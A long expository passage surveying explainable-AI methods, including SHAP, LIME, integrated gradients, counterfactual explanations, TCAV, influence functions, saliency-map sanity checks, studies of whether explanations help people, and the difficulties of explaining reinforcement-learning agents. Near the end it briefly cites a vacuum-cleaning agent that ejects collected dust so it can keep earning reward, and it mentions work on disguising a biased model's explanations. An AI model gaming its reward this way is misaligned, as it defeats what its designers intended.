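Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the file with all features present and the file with none, so the linear model must match the original model's output exactly for both. In the loan example, with the empty file as baseline, Kernel SHAP gives 25 and 35 where LIME gave 30 and 40.

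For a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value simplifies to its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. In the points table from the previous section, each £5,000 of income was worth one point. If the average applicant earns £40,000, an applicant who earns £30,000 gets a SHAP value of −2 for income. US lenders may use the same comparison to choose the reasons they give for a refusal.

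### Why the answers differ

With the empty file as the baseline, the methods give these answers for the applicant who scores 60:

| Method | Job | Record | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 40 | 50 | 90 | How sensitive the score is to each fact while the other stays the same |
| LIME-style fit | 30 | 40 | 70 | The slopes of the linear formula that best imitates the score for files like hers |
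| Integrated gradients | 25 | 35 | 60 | What each fact adds as both grow together from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 25 | 35 | 60 | What each fact adds on average, over every order of adding them |

Without the bank's bonus for having both, all four methods would give 10 and 20. With it, gradients assign the full 30-point bonus to each feature, this LIME fit assigns 20 points of it to each, and the other two methods split it evenly.

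Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they don't always. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues can be adapted to lending. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, one based on the applicant's income and the other on her collateral. If her income supports £10,000 and her collateral £30,000, she can borrow £10,000. Integrated gradients attribute the whole £10,000 to income, because the income-based amount stays the smaller as both amounts grow from zero in proportion. Shapley values attribute £5,000 to each, because the bank would lend nothing if either amount were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

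So a bank that reports "your job contributed 25 points" should also state the method and the baseline. The right number is 40 if the applicant wants to know how many points she would lose by quitting, while 25 is more sensible if she wants to know how her 60 points came about. Reporting the bonus separately would be clearer than either.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem of dividing credit among features. They state which values would have had to differ to change the output, with everything else the same. For example, an applicant with a clean record but no steady job scores 20 points when the bank requires 50, and the explanation is that she would have passed with a steady job. An applicant with neither would have needed both. Feature attribution against the empty file cannot explain the second applicant's rejection, because her file is the baseline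 and every attribution is therefore zero.

For larger models, Wachter and colleagues find the changes by a search. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, while their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original file, $x'$ the altered one, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ the distance between the files. The first term penalises outputs far from the target, and the second penalises large changes to the file. The search repeatedly raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting it from several random points may produce different counterfactuals.

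The result depends on how one measures distance, since £1,000 of income and one late payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by a measure of how much the feature usually varies:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance between people's values for feature $k$ and the median of those values. Adding up absolute differences favours changing a few features over making small changes to many, which makes the result easier to explain.

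The applicant from the previous section had an income of £30,000, debts of £4,000 and one late payment, and was three points short. Suppose the MAD is £15,000 for income, £4,000 for debts and 1 for late payments. The nearest successful file then has an income of £45,000 and is at a distance of 1. If incomes vary less and their MAD is £5,000, that file is at a distance of 3, and the nearest is instead one with no late payments and £2,000 less debt, at a distance of 1.5. The applicant therefore gets different advice even though the bank's rule is the same.

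Wachter and colleagues tried their search on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, which the data records as 0 for white and 1 for black. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. The first results included impossible values for race, such as −0.3, so they allowed only 0 and 1 and rescaled the other features. For one black student with a below-average prediction, the search then changed race to white, raised the exam score from 28 to 33.4 and slightly raised the earlier grades.

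That is evidence that the network's prediction depended on the student's race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something they can't alter.

The same search can also find changes that fool image classifiers. A change too small to see may switch the network's answer from one animal to another. The altered image is mathematically a close counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues think more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images.

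### Concepts instead of pixels

A heat map can show that a network used the middle of a zebra photograph, but not whether the stripes mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that lets users test the effect of the stripes directly, even if nobody labelled stripes in the training data.

The user collects a set of random pictures and a set of examples of the concept, perhaps 30 pictures of striped things. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activity of the units in one layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

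The next step is to take a zebra photograph, move its activity in that layer slightly in the direction of "striped", and see whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. The rate of change is a gradient in the direction of the concept:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's activity for photograph $x$ and $h$ is the rest of the calculation, from that layer to the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. If stripes raise the score in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. This makes TCAV a global method that covers a whole category, although it is built from measurements on single photographs.

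Even a meaningless set of pictures will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Concepts that passed included red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. The score depends only on whether each effect is positive, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets a 1.

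The quality of a concept also depends on the examples used to define it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, a pattern common on business suits.

### Which training examples mattered

All the methods so far take the trained model as it is. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traces a prediction back to the training data by estimating how the prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Removing the example and retraining would measure this directly, but doing so for thousands of examples would take too long.

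Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example $z$ and a test case $z_{test}$,

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test}, \hat\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $L$ for the loss. The last factor describes how the training example pulls on the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples resist that pull. The first factor converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the error on the test case. Removing one of $n$ examples changes that error by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

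For example, a simple lending model might have one parameter, the share of past customers who repaid, and predict that share for everyone. If 80 of 100 customers repaid, it predicts 0.8. The influence formula estimates that removing one customer who defaulted would raise the prediction by 0.8/100, to 0.808. The exact value is 80/99, or about 0.8081.

The estimate gets worse for groups. Adding up the influences of all 20 defaulters gives an estimated prediction of 0.96 without them, but the actual prediction would be exactly 1. The formula assumes a very small change to the training data, and removing the defaulters takes out a fifth of it. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for groups that made the estimates more accurate for linear models.

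Influence functions also assume that training has found the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which isn't generally true of deep networks. For a network with two million weights, $H$ would have four trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it and approximate only the products they need.

An influential training example can be harmful. Koh and Liang found a handwritten 7 that made their model less confident that another 7 was a 7, apparently because the model treated the two as very different. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a training example a positive score if the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example, and a negative score if it would be more confident.

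### Models that explain themselves

Nobody needs LIME or SHAP to explain the two-input loan score if the bank publishes it. The bank can tell the applicant that she got 10 points for her job, 20 for her record and 30 for having both. It can also write the same score as a rule list, in which the first rule that fits decides:

1. If she has a steady job and a clean record, the score is 60.
2. Otherwise, if she has a clean record, it is 20.
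3. Otherwise, if she has a steady job, it is 10.
4. Otherwise, it is 0.

Each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. Someone with a clean record gets 20 points under the second rule only because the first didn't apply, so an explanation of her score has to mention her lack of a steady job. In a list of 50 rules, explaining a score from the last rule would mean going through 49 conditions that failed.

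The formula version is a small additive model like those in the previous section, with one term per feature and some terms for pairs of features. The pneumonia model, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk, had 56 such terms. According to Weld and Bansal, its risk curve for age was low and steady for young patients and rose quickly after 67. It jumped at 86, perhaps because doctors treated very old patients less aggressively, and dropped for patients over 100. Doctors who think a curve is wrong can redraw it on screen, which changes the model.

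Weld and Bansal suggest judging a model by whether a person can predict how changing one feature would change the output. In a model without pair terms, the person needs only one curve to do this. With pair terms, the person also has to know the values of the other features. For example, losing a job lowers the loan applicant's score by 40 points if her record is clean and by 10 if it isn't.

### What the post hoc methods take for granted

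The post hoc methods need a fixed function. LIME and the counterfactual search query the same model many times and assume it doesn't change between queries. If the bank retrains its model next month, an income of £45,000 may no longer be enough. Influence functions deal with training, but they also start from one finished set of parameters.

Apart from TCAV's totals for a category, the methods explain each input separately from all others. They change parts of the applicant's file and hold everything outside it fixed. The altered file may describe a person who couldn't exist, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar combinations of features could distort Shapley values.

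The standard methods also need one output to explain, usually a single number. A network with 1,000 categories produces 1,000 scores, so the user first has to pick one. LIME explains each category separately.

Finally, each method needs something to compare with. Integrated gradients need a baseline such as a black image, SHAP uses an average over other cases, LIME greys out patches, and a counterfactual needs a target. Even a gradient compares the input with a slightly different one. These comparisons play the role of Miller's "foil", but a programmer usually chooses them in advance, without knowing which alternative the applicant had in mind.

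A loan file meets these requirements fairly easily. The robot that took a detour is a harder case because each move changes its next input.

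## How explanations were tested and what the tests found

A bank that runs LIME on a refused application always gets a list of scores, even if the scores misrepresent the network or don't help anyone who reads them. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers largely judged explanations by the principle "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

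The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do a real task. Loan officers might decide applications with and without explanations while researchers count the mistakes the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people. In one of their examples, researchers would judge a program that gives homework hints by how well the students do on a later test.

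Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one, so researchers can recruit ordinary people instead of experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. The first task mostly measures what people like, while the other two test their understanding.

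In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers measure a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of rules in a list, instead of testing the explanation on people. This is inexpensive, but it assumes that shorter lists are easier to use, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of models that human experiments have already validated. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

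Tests of faithfulness don't need people either, but for a better reason: as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can tell by looking at an explanation whether it matches a network's calculation.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by destroying what a network had learned. A map that depends on the network's training should then change.

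"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. They redrew the saliency maps after each step and compared them with the originals. In the second, they trained a new network on pictures whose labels had been shuffled. It memorised over 95% of the false labels but could only guess at new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The paper uses medical scans as an example. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

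Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, also failed. It takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so the detail that made its pictures look convincing hardly depended on the network's training.

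With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for "bird" might now count against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from its baseline value. Suppose an image has two pixels, one black (0) and one white (1), and a linear model gives them weights of 3 and 2. With a black baseline, the attributions are 0 and 2. If the weights change to −5 and −4, the attributions are 0 and −4. The white pixel stands out both times, so a map that shows only the size of each score still traces the shape of a white digit on a black background.

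Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which outlines shapes and needs no training. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, so the fact that a map traces the bird is not enough to show that it explains the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test and found that its outcome depends on the task and the data. The researchers built images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its map for a random network looked clearly different. A single object often dominates an ordinary photograph, so almost any map will probably highlight it.

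So a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still work elsewhere. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a program that drew a new random map each time would pass. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new method for image networks and reports that the maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized.

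### When two methods disagree

The previous section showed that standard methods can give different scores for the same two-input formula. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) investigated how often this happens in practice. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

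Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Here are two invented explanations of the same loan refusal, with a minus for features that lowered the score:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
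| 1 | Income (−) | Debts (−) |
| 2 | Debts (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Length of residence (−) | Length of residence (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that both lists contain, here 3 out of 3. Only length of residence has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement is 2/3, because one list shows length of residence as helping and the other shows it as hurting. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

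Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for the news articles, where the features are words. Most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its position for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

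On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of several noisy copies of an input, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply a gradient by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline, which the other two methods don't do. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and neither result has to be wrong.

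On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

People who use these methods have no settled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide if the purpose is to catch a model doing something unexpected, such as relying on a watermark.

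Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents (12 of only 14) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve such conflicts in their own work or didn't know how to resolve them.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) concluded that popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP are unreliable, because someone who wants to hide a model's bias can make its explanations look harmless. An auditor should therefore be wary of such explanations from a company with something to hide.

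*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them, and lets the developer control how much. But agreement alone is weak evidence that either of two methods is right, because both can mislead in the same way.

### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Suppose a bank's score depends only on income. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 20, and someone who earns nothing scores 0. With zero income as the baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP both attribute 20 points to the applicant's income, because the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores.

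The score might rise by half a point per £1,000 of income. Or it might rise by one point per £1,000 up to £30,000, reach 30, and then fall by one point per £1,000, perhaps because the product is meant for people on low incomes. Both formulas give 20 points at £40,000, so the attribution is 20 either way. The applicant can't tell from that number whether a pay rise would help, because it would raise the score under the first formula and lower it under the second.

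Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up rule that fixed the attribution at 20. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

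Imagine a rule that looks at an attribution and declares that the score is either rising or falling with income. Its sensitivity and specificity are the success rates it can guarantee for each of the two kinds of model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

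The proof works much like the income example. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then change it between her and the baseline to give the attribution any value they choose. They can therefore build two models with the same attribution, even though one model's output rises near the applicant and the other's falls.

The theorem assumes a model this flexible, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. It also describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature of an example up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the response.

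SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both tasks concerned small changes near the example. No method did well on images, but the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, which is a strict test for heat maps that people read by region.

The attributions are still correct, since the applicant's score does differ from the baseline by twenty points. The error is in what people conclude from that number. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results. A value of zero doesn't guarantee that, because effects can cancel out.

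Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. The bank can enter a higher income and look at the score. Harder questions take more runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a ten-pixel watermark's effect on an image classifier over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

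*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can't represent some very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can. Scoring groups resembles the earlier suggestion that a bank should list separately the 30-point bonus for having both a steady job and a clean record.

### Whether explanations help people decide

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models made the same predictions and differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see their workings.

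Participants who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

This weakens the case for testing explanations on simplified tasks alone. Predicting a model's output is one of the human-grounded tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, and the small, clear models passed it. Anyone who ran only that test would have expected them to improve decisions too. The finding also complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models. A points table may still be the better choice for the bank because outsiders can check it, but loan officers won't necessarily catch more errors by looking at it.

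In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied whether a person and an AI system together can do better than either alone. They noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. If a loan officer is right about 70 applicants in 100 and a program is right about 90, she would do best to accept all its advice. Anything that persuades her to agree with the program more often will therefore tend to raise her accuracy, even if she learns nothing about when it is wrong.

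Bansal and colleagues tested explanations using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people who saw the AI's recommendations did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't increase this benefit, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared AI advice without explanations to advice with explanations based on features, examples or both. In a randomised experiment, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three explanation styles improved people's reliance on the AI. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the researchers note that several earlier studies had also found no evidence of improvement.

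The evidence from professionals is also discouraging. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians used a deliberately biased AI that came with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations were therefore not an adequate safeguard, though the drop doesn't show that they did harm, because it combines their effect with that of the biased advice. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

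These results are hard to reconcile with DARPA's conclusion from its own user studies that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The tasks differed, so both could be true in their own settings. But explanations seem to increase people's willingness to accept advice more reliably than they improve people's ability to judge it.

### How rarely researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 also contained terms that suggested tests with people, and 16 of those were off topic. The researchers read the remaining 237 and found a human study in 128, which is 54% of the papers they read and 0.7% of the whole collection.

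The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search counted a paper as a possible human study only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not among the accepted words, although "user study" is a common name for this kind of experiment. Krishna and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues use "user study" in their abstracts but none of the required phrases, so the search would apparently have missed both papers. The search also excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English.

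The total of 18,254 is also a questionable basis for comparison. It includes any paper with the right keywords, and some of these papers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which other scientists can check directly. Suh and colleagues concede that such work may not need a human study, though they believe it is a small minority.

They reply that even if their search had missed nine out of every ten human studies, the true figure would be only 7%. They also cite Meike Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five included an evaluation with users, and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. One in five is probably a more accurate figure than 0.7% for papers that propose new methods, but it is still low for a field meant to make AI understandable to people.

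The studies were also often poorly designed or reported. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many used college students to evaluate tools intended for doctors or pilots. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that compared a new explanation with an obviously bad one, or simply asked participants whether they thought something was explainable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's results suggest that answers to that question are weak evidence of whether an explanation improves decisions.

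### The 2026 critique and the replies to it

In *Beyond Explainable AI*, Afroogh and colleagues, a large group from universities and technology companies, argue that better methods can't solve these problems. Despite the paper's broad title, they object only to post hoc explanations that aim to give end users justified trust in complex models. They leave aside interpretable models and tools for developers.

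Their central argument, which they call the deep-superficial paradox, is that explanations can't be both truthful and useful to their intended users. A faithful account of how a large network reached its answer is too complicated for most users, while a simple account, such as a bar chart of feature scores, is easy to follow but omits or misrepresents most of the calculation.

They also accuse the field of confusing facts about a model with facts about the world. A model can rely on features that have no connection with what it predicts. Suppose a tumour makes part of an X-ray brighter, but so does a shorter exposure. A good model would subtract the effect of exposure, and an attribution method might then rate exposure as very important, although it has nothing to do with cancer. Statisticians would call exposure a suppressor variable here. The attribution describes the model correctly, but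 a doctor could easily mistake it for a claim about the disease.

Even a correct explanation may not tell an expert anything new. Afroogh and colleagues describe radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a tissue sample. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which they have already seen.

Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test and certify what AI systems do, so that users can rely on the systems without understanding them. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works.

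An explanation can be incomplete and still be true, so the paradox is less of an obstacle than it seems. The counterfactual about an income of £45,000 leaves out nearly everything about the network, but the applicant can understand it and the bank can check it. The paradox means that a short account of a large network can't be complete, but short answers to specific questions can still be correct, and these are what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

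Despite the critique, explanation tools are also useful for debugging, as Afroogh and colleagues accept. A developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. When LIME suggested that a classifier relied on message headers, the classifier's developers could have removed the headers and measured the accuracy again. A misleading explanation wastes some of a developer's time, but a loan officer or a patient may have no way to discover the mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. But the explanation method has to depend on the model, and Adebayo's tests suggest that guided backpropagation often doesn't.

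The critique is less consistent about trust. Afroogh and colleagues object both that explanations make people rely on wrong answers and that explanations can reduce trust by revealing a system's limits. They acknowledge that losing trust may be a success if the system doesn't deserve it. A better goal is for people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and the experiments give the critics their strongest evidence when explanations are judged by that goal.

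Certification would not serve every purpose of explanations. Clinical trials can establish that a painkiller usually works, which is mainly what a patient wants. But a bank using a certified model might still refuse an applicant because of an error in her file, and she can't contest the error unless someone tells her which facts counted against her.

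## What changes when decisions come in sequence

A bank can check a counterfactual about a refused loan by running its scoring program once more on an altered application. But running an agent's policy once more gives only the next action, and the reasons for that action may depend on what happens several steps later.

Suppose an agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it collects a reward of 4 at once and the episode ends. If it goes right, it gets nothing for the first step, then crosses a hazard where it loses 2 on average, and then reaches a prize worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values are

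$$Q(\text{left}) = 4, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0 + 0.9 \times (-2) + 0.9^2 \times 10 = -1.8 + 8.1 = 6.3$$

so the agent should go right.

Now suppose the agent is a neural network that receives the layout as a picture, and somebody draws a saliency map for its choice. The map lights up the prize. This may be entirely correct, since covering the prize might make the network choose left. But a person who asks why the agent accepts the hazard needs to know that, seen from the fork, the prize is worth 8.1 and the hazard costs only 1.8. She can't get that from the picture, which contains neither the average loss nor the discount factor. Changing any one of the numbers makes left the better choice:

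| Change | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 4 |
| Discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average loss of 5 instead of 2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Prize of 7 instead of 10 | 3.87 | 4 |

The picture could look the same in all four cases.

As with the robot's detour, the action values don't show whether the path involves harm, since a harmless path to a prize of about 7.8 would also be worth 6.3. Some methods keep a separate total for each kind of reward, which here would show the −1.8 and the 8.1.

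### What an explanation of a policy has to cover

The prize arrives two steps after the choice that led to it, so the agent has to learn which earlier action deserves the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning with all its estimates starting at 0, and loses exactly 2 at the hazard every time. To keep the arithmetic short, let each new estimate replace the old one completely. If the agent goes right three times, its estimates develop like this:

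| After run | Going right at the fork | Crossing the hazard | Taking the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7 | 10 |

After the second run, only the loss at the hazard has affected the estimate at the fork. If training stopped then, the agent would go left, and the true explanation would be that training had ended too early. A loan model doesn't have this problem, because each past customer's file includes the right answer.

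Outcomes can also depend on chance. An average loss of 2 could be a one-in-five chance of losing 10. Going right would then return 8.1 in four episodes out of five, on average, and −0.9 in the other. Someone who sees only an episode with the loss will probably think the agent made a mistake.

An agent's inputs also depend on its own past actions, so an agent that goes left never sees the hazard. One can write down how this differs from supervised learning. If supervised inputs are independent, the probability of a set of them is $P(x_1)P(x_2)\cdots P(x_n)$, and the model $f$ appears nowhere in it. The probability of an episode is

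$$P(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

which contains both the policy $\pi$ and the environment's transition function $p$. The return then depends on the rewards and the discount factor as well. A saliency map of the policy examines $\pi$ alone, in one state.

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, say that so few papers explain reinforcement learning because of credit assignment, delayed rewards and the loss of independent data. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the consequences with a small grid in which an agent has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and crossing them carries a small risk of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a true answer could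 refer to the past (it has picked up the blue key), the future (the blue lock is that way) or a preference (the route over the ice is faster, and the agent accepts the risk).

The explanation should also include the reward function, because designers can get that function wrong. If they forget to penalise the hazard, the agent goes right however dangerous the hazard is. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. A map of the dust might explain each of the vacuum cleaner's movements, but only the reward function explains why it ejects the dust.

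People often ask about behaviour over a whole episode, such as whether an agent is avoiding an enemy or just happens to be moving away from it. A single action isn't enough to answer that question, because it fits both descriptions.

### A policy at one moment is still a function

These differences arguably matter less than they seem to, because at any given moment a policy can be treated as a classifier of states. Gajcin and Dusparic accept this, although most of their paper is about the differences. They point out that the opacity has the same source in both cases, usually a neural network, and that a method that needs only inputs and outputs can therefore explain an agent's choice in a particular state. Researchers have already used LIME, SHAP and saliency maps in this way.

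The argument is correct for questions about the present input, such as which part of the screen affected this action. That more actions will follow makes little difference there. An engineer can also apply the same methods to $Q(s,a)$, which is also a function and already includes a forecast of later rewards. But that forecast is a single number, and the methods divide it among parts of the screen, while the question about the hazard requires dividing it among future events.

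### Saliency maps on Atari games

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to apply saliency maps to agents. It came from Oregon State University, one of the teams in DARPA's programme, and studied agents that played Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Each agent was a network with an "actor" output, which gave a probability for each action, and a "critic" output, which estimated the return the agent could expect from then on.

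The researchers blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the outputs changed. They preferred a blur to the grey square that Zeiler and Fergus had used on photographs, because a grey square adds new edges and colours. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$, the actor's saliency is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

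where $\pi_u$ stands for the actor's scores before the network converts them into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ for all the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the patch blurred in the latest one. A similar formula gives a map for the critic. The formula includes earlier frames because the agents had a memory, so even at one moment the policy was a function of more than the current screen.

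The maps changed the researchers' minds about an agent that played Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the map showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's choices depended mostly on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent always reacted the same way.

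In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can score repeatedly from behind it. The critic's map was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later, the tunnel's location lit up and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

The researchers also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent was most likely to make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints.

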